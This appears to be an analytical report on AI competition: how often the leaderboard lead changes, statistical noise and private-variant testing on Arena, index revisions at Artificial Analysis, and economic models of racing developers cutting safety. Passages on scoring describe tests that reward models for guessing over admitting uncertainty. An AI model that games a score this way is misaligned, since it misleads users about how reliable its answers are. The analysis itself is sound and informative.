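According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. On the ECI, however, Kimi K3 was almost 4 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, which are early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each new era, open models took half as long to match that era's first closed model as in the era before. Open models can still trail the current leader by a steady lag, because by the time one matches the first reasoning model, closed developers have already released better ones.

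Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Such percentages are hard to interpret. A gap of 5 points on the ECI is about 3% of the leader's score, but it would be about 8% if Epoch AI had set the scale so that GPT-5 scored 50 instead of 150.

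### How often the lead changed hands

First-wins predicts that the order will freeze, while last-wins predicts that it will keep changing. Epoch AI calculated that 17 models took the lead on the ECI between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The lead passed from one company to another nine times, and in the other eight cases a developer overtook its own earlier model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes all 17 cases as the lead changing hands.

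Five of those changes came in 2025 and 2026:

| Date | New leader | Model | Points above the previous leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 2.4 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 |

From the start of 2025 to 1 September 2026, OpenAI led about 80% of the time, Anthropic 14% and Google 6%. The leader changed during this period, but OpenAI kept regaining the lead.

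The exact count is uncertain because the 90% ranges of the two models overlap in all five cases, and because Epoch AI recalculates old scores when it adds new results. In the scores it published in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6) was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9), which would have given Google the lead for two weeks in February and March. In the September scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro (154.6) was behind GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2).

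The lead has not moved at random among equal developers either. xAI and Meta never led, although xAI came within 0.6 points of first place in July 2025 and Meta was 1 point behind in July 2024. All nine changes of leader were among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If each new leader had been equally likely to be any of the other four American developers in the first table, there would be only about a 1% chance that two or more of the five never led.

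The record fits a field in which three developers have lasting advantages, such as money, computing power or experience, but stay close enough to overtake one another. Neither a fixed order nor constant reshuffling describes it well. First place might add to those advantages, but the order can be explained without that effect, since a developer that is faster than its rivals for other reasons would also lead most of the time.

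### Entry, exit and the number of players

The models with a fixed set of players leave out newcomers. Thinking Machines released its first models on the ECI in July 2026 and started only about 12 points behind the leader, whereas a newcomer under first-wins would start at the bottom and stay there. A real newcomer can rent chips, hire experienced people and learn from published research before it releases a model.

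Three other developers, Baichuan and 01.AI in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, had models on the index in 2023 but have none released in 2025 or 2026. They may still be training models that Epoch AI hasn't scored. Either way, their absence narrows the measured spread.

A merger can quickly change a developer's resources. Epoch AI notes that xAI had been the only major independent AI developer to own most of the computing power it used. After SpaceX bought xAI, that computing power became part of a larger business that also serves xAI's rivals.

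With so few developers, one company can determine the trend. The standard deviation among the five American developers rose to 7.8 points in January 2026 and fell to 3.0 by September, mainly because Meta went months without a competitive model and then released one. The gap between first and last among the other four was 11.9 points in January 2025, 5.6 in September 2025, 8.2 in January 2026 and 6.3 in September 2026.

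### A test of what rank does

The best way to isolate the effect of rank would be to compare developers just above and just below a given place on a leaderboard. When two models' scores differ by less than the margin of error, as many do on Arena, chance largely decides which one ranks higher. Any later difference in their developers' customers, job applicants, investment or growth would then be due to the rank.

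Recalculated scores could also help separate the effect of rank from that of quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell below GPT-5.3 Codex when Epoch AI recalculated its scores, though neither model had changed. If customers had then switched from Gemini to Codex, a change in relative quality couldn't have been the reason. Arena would be a better place to look for such cases, because customers probably follow it more closely.

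No published study appears to have made either comparison for AI developers. One difficulty is that developers can try several versions of a model and release the one that comes out just ahead, in which case the winner of a near-tie isn't random. Another is that one developer may take customers from the other, which would make the effect of rank look twice as large.

The small number of developers is a bigger problem if a study measures growth in capability. Across the five American developers, gains over the first eight months of 2025 had a standard deviation of 4.5 points. If a narrow win added 1 point over such a period, a study would need about 300 narrow winners and 300 narrow losers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it added 3 points, the study would need about 35 of each. A study of customers' spending could find an answer much sooner, because spending can change within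 days of a new ranking.

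## What leaderboards measure and what they lead developers to do

Anyone studying the effects of rank also needs to know how well a published rank reflects capability, because different leaderboards can rank the same developers very differently. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second among all models, one point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The following month, OpenAI's highest-ranked model was 23rd on Arena's leaderboard for text conversations. Arena asks users which of two answers to their own prompts they prefer, while Artificial Analysis mostly tests models on exam questions and long work tasks.

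### Votes turned into ratings

If Arena ranked models by the share of votes they won, those that happened to meet weak opponents would come out too high. It therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that finds the ratings that best explain all the votes. If A's rating is d points above B's, the predicted chance that a user prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A model rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to win 64% of the votes between them. So a model that wins 64% of its votes against opponents rated 1300 gets a rating of about 1400. A model that wins only half its votes against opponents rated 1450 gets a rating of 1450 and ranks higher.

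In November, Arena gave Google's top two models ratings of 1526 ± 10, from 4,273 votes, and 1522 ± 5, from 20,779 votes. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* explains that the ± figures are 95% intervals. If the two errors are independent, the first model leads by 4 ± 11 points, so the second could easily be better. Extra votes narrow the intervals only slowly. Models with more than 60,000 votes still have errors of about ± 4, or about ± 6 for the difference between two of them.

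Arena also publishes the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold. The leader's range was 1st to 3rd. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 24th after about 4,000 votes but could have been anywhere from 9th to 50th. On another Arena board with fewer votes, the first-placed model's range was 1st to 13th.

### Averages of test scores

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each category counts for 25%. Averages like this also depend partly on chance, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

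Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the number of tasks and attempts, which is enough for a rough estimate of the error. In Terminal-Bench-Science, models attempt 70 scientific research tasks on a computer, three times each. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, a difference of about eight attempts out of 210. The standard error of that difference from chance alone is up to 4.8 points.

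For the whole index, the same calculation gives a standard error of up to about 1.2 points for the difference between two leading models. The calculation leaves out AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that uses a rating instead of a pass rate. Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead could therefore be due to chance.

The weights also affect the measured spread. In Raschka's gallery of model profiles, Mistral Large 4 totals 26 points, 32 behind Claude Opus 5.5. In science alone, it scores 13, against about 60 for Opus. If Artificial Analysis gave science more weight, the gap would grow even if neither model changed.

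### The best of ten tries

Arena lets developers test unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels. Suppose ten variants are equally good and each collects about 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's policy. Each rating then has a standard error of about 10 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer that publishes only the top variant's score gains about 15 points without improving the model. On the text board that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, 15 extra points would have lifted the 15th of 427 models to fifth place.

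| Variants tested | Average gain in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 4,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points | 11 points |

The gain shrinks if voting continues after the release. If the first 1,000 votes rate a model 15 points too high and another 9,000 votes are accurate on average, the combined rating is about 1.5 points too high.

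In practice the variants also differ in quality. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the error. The best score is then expected to be about 22 points above the mean. About 11 of those points reflect users' real preference for the chosen variant, and the other 11 disappear as votes accumulate.

A developer that can hide its poor results can gamble on an outstanding score without risking a bad one, unlike the contestants in Fang and colleagues' risk-taking model. But private testing changes the gaps between developers only if some do more of it than others. If every developer tests ten variants, all their scores rise by about the same amount.

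### The dispute over Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Google tested ten in the first three months of that year, and academic laboratories tested none.

They also entered two identical copies of a model, which were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Given the published errors, identical models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time, so the result shows how noisy the ranks are but doesn't reveal a fault in the ratings. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between, and chance alone would seldom produce a 38-point gap.

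The main disagreement is over the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. The first requires a standard deviation of 65 points among the variants' scores, and the second requires 27. Arena replied that they had chosen the standard deviation arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. Noise alone would give a similar gain of about 13 points. Gains of 50 or 100 points would require real differences among the variants, and much of the advantage would then come from choosing a variant that Arena's users do like more.

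They also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues concluded that Arena had favoured a few large developers. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

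Private testing may also explain some changes of leader. Google took first place on Arena on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on the 20th, and regained it on the 21st with another version. Singh and colleagues think a developer is unlikely to lead twice in a week unless it is testing several variants at once. Such changes are weak evidence of which developer is improving faster.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under an earlier version of its *Leaderboard Policy*, from when it was called LMArena, a score was provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model that developers tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until it receives enough fresh votes. Arena also began to remove votes from users with anomalous voting patterns. In May 2026, when it started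 counting votes from a new type of comparison, it corrected for a bias towards the answer on the left and for an advantage to models from the same company as those that wrote the earlier answers in the conversation.

The leaderboard's operator did not adopt the two main recommendations of Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every variant's score and set a fixed limit on the number of variants. Under its April 2026 policy, it still allows several private variants and shares their results only with the developer.

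### Working on the score itself

Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular leaderboard. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that investors now use Arena scores to judge billions of dollars of investment, so the incentive is strong. In an earlier post, Willison (2025) quoted Arena's statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly available version to the board.

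To measure the effect of such training, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. As that share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that imitates Arena, more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result needn't carry over to human voters. ArenaHard's scores agree closely with Arena's across ordinary models, but they might not for a model trained on Arena data.

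Fixed tests have the same weakness. Reiter (2025) reports that OpenAI published a much higher score for its o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, than Alejandro Cuadron got when running the test independently. Reiter attributes the difference to changes OpenAI made to how it ran the test, which may be justifiable but make comparisons with other models meaningless.

Lazear and Rosen's tournament can also model developers that raise their scores both by real improvement and by gaming. In the earlier example, the prizes differ by 4, each contestant's luck has a standard deviation of 1, and real improvement of r costs r²/2. If raising the score by g through gaming costs g², each developer increases both activities until another unit of either would cost 1.13, so r is 1.13 and g is 0.56. Gaming then accounts for a third of the rise in scores. Two identical developers game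 equally, so gaming doesn't change their order or the gap between them, but it makes both scores overstate capability.

A more precise leaderboard doesn't necessarily solve this problem. If the standard deviation of luck halves, extra points are more likely to decide the contest, so developers do twice as much of both activities and gaming still accounts for a third. To lower that share, the organiser has to make gaming harder, for example by keeping the questions secret. More votes do reduce selective submission, because it exploits the error itself.

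Gaming distorts the spread when it is cheaper for some developers than for others. If one of the two developers could game at half the cost, it would gain another 0.56 points on its rival without being more capable.

### How ceilings and new tests change the spread

Even without gaming, a test can hide a real gap or magnify a small one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, assumes that a model's score on a test rises roughly in a straight line with capability, except that it stays at 0% when the test is too hard and at 100% when it is too easy. The paper then estimates the difficulty of tests and the capability of models together.

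Suppose three models have capabilities of 40, 60 and 80. Scores on an easy test rise from 0% at a capability of 0 to 100% at 50, and scores on a hard test rise from 0% at 50 to 100% at 100.

| Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 0% |
| 60 | 100% | 20% |
| 80 | 100% | 60% |

The top two models tie on the easy test and are 40 points apart on the hard one, so switching to the hard test would make the gap between them appear to grow even though neither model had changed.

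Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which people create a benchmark to separate current models, developers raise their scores until it no longer separates them, and attention moves to a new benchmark. The measured gap between models tends to shrink as a test ages and to widen again when a harder test replaces it.

Removing solved questions has a similar effect. CritPt v2, a physics test, has 70 research-level problems, but Artificial Analysis counts only 40, leaving out 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. If two models solve all 30, dropping those problems multiplies the gap between their scores by 70/40, or 1.75, so a gap of 16 points becomes 28.

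### The revision that took the gap from 3 points to 12

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index. Under version 4.3, the best open-weight model had been 3 points behind the leader. Under version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 12 points behind with 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best models with weights already available to download, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32 and were 26 points behind.

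Tests that Artificial Analysis carried over unchanged make up only 35% of the revised index. It removed a test of professional tasks, one of scientific programming and one of reasoning over long documents. It added Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode 2.0. In FrontierCode 2.0, models change real software projects and are graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the result. Artificial Analysis also replaced or revised its physics test, its factual knowledge test and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

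The published scores show where most of the 12 points came from.

| Test | Status | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | New, public | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | Revised, public | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | New, private | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | At least 2.7 points |
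| CritPt v2, hard problems | Revised, private | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |
| The other five tests | Mostly unchanged | 50% | | | About 1 point at most |

On half of the index, then, the two models were nearly level, and almost the whole gap came from four new or revised tests.

One explanation is that developers of open models had tuned them to familiar public questions. Artificial Analysis emphasised that 60% of the index now uses private questions or answers, up from a minority. Kimi K3.1 Pro also came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test that had been in the index since September. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the two public tests in the table contribute more to it than the two private ones. The new tests may be harder, which lets the strongest models show an advantage that the old tests hid. Kimi may also be weaker at science than at other work. Separating these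 explanations would require giving the same models old and new questions of equal difficulty on the same subjects.

An earlier revision had a similar effect. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 60 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 54. In June, after a revision that put more weight on agent tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored them at 55 and 43, doubling the gap from 6 points to 12.

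Such changes are partly deliberate. Artificial Analysis says it may update how it converts AA-Briefcase ratings into index points, to "maintain meaningful differentiation" between models. That helps customers choose among current models, but it makes the index a poor guide to whether developers are converging. The company now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, this index estimates general capability from many tests, much like Epoch AI's index, which has no maximum score.

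Private tests have a drawback too, because outsiders can't easily check a secret question for mistakes or find out whether a developer saw it in advance. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper on the risks of relying on private evaluators, uses that term for any organisation that hides part of its testing process, including Arena. It also warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on Arena, even though users keep writing new prompts.

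### When guessing pays

How a test scores wrong answers affects whether developers train their models to say they don't know. If only correct answers count, a model should always guess, because a wrong answer scores no lower than declining to answer.

AA-Omniscience, the index's test of factual knowledge, has 3,000 questions and contributes 15% of the total. Ten of those percentage points depend on accuracy. The other five depend on the guessing rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. It is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to declining to answer, among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly.

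Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and would guess right on a fifth of the rest.

| What the model does when unsure | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Index points for accuracy | Index points for not guessing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 60% | 0% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| Always guesses | 68% | 100% | 6.8 | 0 | 6.8 |

Guessing adds 0.8 points for accuracy but subtracts 5 for the guessing rate. A model that normally declines when unsure would gain by answering a doubtful question only if it had more than a 56% chance of being right.

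These few points matter when the leaders are close. A model that cut its guessing rate by 20 percentage points without losing accuracy would gain one point on the index, equal to the gap between first and second place in October. Artificial Analysis added the test in January 2026 and raised the weight on not guessing from 4% to 5% in September. But HLE-Diamond gives credit only for correct answers, so to get the highest possible index score, a model that is unsure would guess on HLE-Diamond and decline to answer on the other test.

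Arena found a similar problem in one of its own measures. Until September 2026, its steerability score for AI agents counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user had corrected it. A model that made ten mistakes in 100 turns and fixed nine of them would score 90%, while a model that made only one mistake in 100 turns and didn't fix it would score 0%. Arena now evaluates every turn it can judge, so a model gets credit for being right the first time.

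Scoring can also discourage shortcuts. In AutomationBench-AA, which tests models on office software tasks, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks one of the task's restrictions, however much of the work it completes. FrontierCode gives zero to any attempt in which the model looked up the solution.

### Whether developers specialise

In the October results, Anthropic's models came first on four of the nine tests and OpenAI's on two, while Google, Meta and Moonshot each led one. Some of those first places could be due to luck, since several models have similar scores and most of the tests have fewer than 150 tasks.

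The contrast between Arena and Artificial Analysis is better evidence of specialisation. OpenAI's best model was about 41 points behind Google's on Arena's text board, far more than the margin of error, yet GPT-6 Astra was 7 points ahead of Google's best model on the Artificial Analysis index. A developer can therefore be near the top in technical work and well behind in what users prefer in conversation. Wang and colleagues found earlier that specialisation was too weak to help in choosing a model for each question, but the two findings are compatible because they compared models using tests rather than users' votes.

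Within a single leaderboard, though, developers have a reason to become more alike. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 37% on HLE-Diamond, and each test counts for 10% of the index. Ten more percentage points on either test would add one point to its total. If improvement gets harder as scores rise, Moonshot can gain that point more easily on HLE-Diamond, where it is far behind. Raman and colleagues found this pattern on Arena, where developers gained most in the categories in which they had trailed. A leaderboard for coding alone doesn't reward fixing other weaknesses, so a company that sells mainly to programmers has less reason to develop broadly capable models.

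## How rank affects spending on safety

A leaderboard that scores only capability gives developers no credit for safety work, which takes time and computing power away from improving their scores. In most models of AI races, competition can make developers less careful. The models differ on whether the leader, the follower, or closely matched rivals cut safety most. If closely matched rivals do, a field with a narrow spread of capability is dangerous.

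### Capability minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, proposed a model that many later papers start from. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is

score = c − s.

The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, however small its margin. With probability s the AI is safe, and the winner gets 1 while each loser gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds a rival's success. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster and every team gets 0. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

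Suppose team A has a capability of 2.0, team B has 1.7, both teams know this, and enmity is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 1.5, and B can win by setting its own safety level just below 0.2. B would then have almost a 20% chance of success, which is better than losing. A therefore has to cut its safety, and both teams keep cutting until B has no safety left. B then scores 1.7, and A can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.3, so A wins with a 70% risk of disaster.

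In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If B's capability were 1.2, A would choose a safety level of 0.8, and with a lead of 1 or more, A would be completely safe. The follower is less careful than the leader, but it loses, so its choice matters only through the pressure it puts on the leader.

Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. The table shows the results of their formulas for two teams with an enmity of 1.

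| Standard deviation of capability | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.29 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.58 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1.15 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A wider spread of capability lowers the risk in every column, because skimping on safety is less likely to change who wins. When capabilities are public, the risk in the third row rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five, because the top two of five are usually closer in capability than two teams drawn alone.

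Which teams cut safety depends on what they know about each other's capability. If capabilities are public, the danger arises when the second-ranked team is close behind the leader. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams choose less safety. In that case, with two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and a team with 1.6 chooses 0.8.

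In this model, copying can reduce safety. If B learned enough from A's outputs to raise its capability from 1.2 to 1.7, A's safety would fall from 0.8 to 0.3. A last-wins rule that kept developers level would also lower safety, unless it reduced what they gained by coming first.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied one way to reduce that gain, a pledge by firms to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner donates half, and every firm values the donated half at 60% of what it would be worth to keep. The winner then gets 0.8 instead of 1, and the loser gets 0.3 instead of 0. The loser now gets 0.5 less than the winner, which is 0.625 of the winner's 0.8, so enmity in effect falls from 1 to 0.625, and A's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.48. Bova and colleagues found that firms would often gain from signing the pledge if it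 took effect only once every competitor had signed.

In the original model, even the smallest lead decides the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead models the chance of winning as rising gradually with the lead, and uncertainty about the technology makes small leads matter less. The assumption that safety always slows a developer down is also doubtful when customers want a reliable model.

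### When the leader can afford to wait

Developers in the model of Armstrong and colleagues choose their level of safety once, whereas real developers can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can make these adjustments. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant rate. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

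Suppose the logarithm of a firm's profit rises by 2 for each unit of its own capability and falls by 1 for each unit of its rival's. Each firm can advance by at most 1 unit per unit of time, and the threshold rises by 0.5 units in that time. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with the threshold, each firm's log profit grows faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 per unit of time. If one firm slows to the threshold's pace while the other races, the slower firm's log profit grows more slowly by 0.5 × 2 = 1 per unit of time than if it had kept racing.

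If the risk of disaster per unit of time, suitably averaged over the race, is below 0.5, both firms do better racing than going slowly, so restraint cannot last. Above 1, both firms racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or restraint can last. Both firms would prefer to go slowly together, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens should race too.

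In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the risk is 0.9 and the leader starts at the threshold, slightly ahead. If the leader slows until its rival catches up and the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That small loss is enough to rule out slowing, unless the rival will also slow down once the two are level.

When restraint works, the leader waits and the follower races until it has caught up. If the follower also held back, the leader would have no reason to wait, because it would be giving up growth without getting any closer to joint restraint. The leader also stops waiting if it is too far above the threshold. So cooperation has not necessarily failed when the follower races.

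*Racing to the Precipice* treats knowledge of rivals' capabilities as a danger, but Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. When firms in their model see each other's progress only after a fixed delay, restraint at intermediate levels of risk lasts only if the delay is short. With a longer delay, a firm that secretly races can build a lead before its rival responds. The two results are compatible because learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners in a single decision, while firms in a continuing relationship need to see each other's progress so that they can punish cheating.

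The size of the gap matters in models of states as well as firms. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, uses a risky technology only if it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* considers a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for leading are high, the size of the gap determines whether such rivals can avoid a race.

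### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Developers might go too fast even without a prize for coming first, because each bears only part of the harm from a disaster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate this shared hazard from the contest for first place.

The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each spend a fixed 5% of their computing power on safety and choose how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. A slower company has more time to learn about safety before it reaches each new level of capability. A disaster at any company destroys what all three would have earned.

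The companies also compete for a prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival by 2.5, so the size of the lead matters. Under a first-wins rule, even the smallest lead would decide the contest.

A company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the sensitivity of the contest to a month's head start, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the two terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, so a month's delay must remove about 8.3 percentage points of hazard to be worthwhile for a company. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint value would accept the delay if it removed 0.25 points. N multiplies r because each company counts only a third of the hazard its own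 research adds.

| What the companies respond to | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest and a third of their own hazard | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest and all of their own hazard | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, and a third of their own hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

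Removing the contest first lowers the probability by 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule, or 91%. If the shared-hazard problem is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts a third of its hazard behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large. Gan's average for the contest's share over the two orders is 65%.

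The split also depends on how dangerous the period is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when he removes it second. The average is 44%, which is less than the shared hazard explains.

These percentages are less informative than they look because Gan did not measure how strongly companies respond to the prize. He assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research and chose the value of κ that produces this result. He justifies the contest by arguing that nothing else in the model could make them go that fast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. No value of κ produces the assumed spending if the period is shorter than about 13 months or the probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8%. Gan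 mentions surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of that probability were 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed race.

The comparisons between situations are more informative than the exact shares. If only one company adopts the common rule's slow pace, its two rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 57%. Making the contest half as sensitive to a head start lowers that probability to 49%, without any agreement on speed.

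### When everyone publishes everything

Gan finds that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published all its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also speed up all the others, so each would take full account of the hazard it added.

This seems to contradict the result that closer rivals take more risks. The results differ because teams with equal capabilities can still beat one another by cutting safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, while nothing a company does puts it ahead in Gan's model of full publication. Actual copying is closer to the Armstrong model because it is slow and incomplete, which leaves a lead worth competing for. Gan also points out that foreign rivals could read the published findings.

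### More competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. In Gan's results, the probability of catastrophe also rises, from 53% with two companies to 81% with four, while the period shortens from 28 months to 15.

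Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but it can reduce the risk when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety.

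The models differ on whether one firm's restraint leads its rivals to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down when a firm can credibly commit to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each company earns anyway, and by speeding up if it is small.

### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of these ideas on people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of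 being the last.

Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which tied players shared. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk, set at 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

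Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added the 10% condition to look for a larger contrast.

In a search for other patterns across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the clearest was a response to the rival's last move. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

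The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of Unsafe play by about a quarter. This was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the version that left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate linked being ahead to slightly more Unsafe play.

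The rules could also explain any risk-taking by players who were behind. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose earned 1.4 more per round by playing Unsafe, at no risk. Such a player had a reason to choose Unsafe even without fearing falling behind. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the models of AI races assume a disaster that hits everyone.

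Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread. They report that it reproduces the pattern across the three conditions. But at its standard settings, the model predicts Unsafe play in about 98% of decisions when the maximum risk is 60%, and in about 2% when it is 90%. The participants showed no such difference. The model fits their behavior only when success has very little influence on which strategies spread.

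### Language models playing the same race

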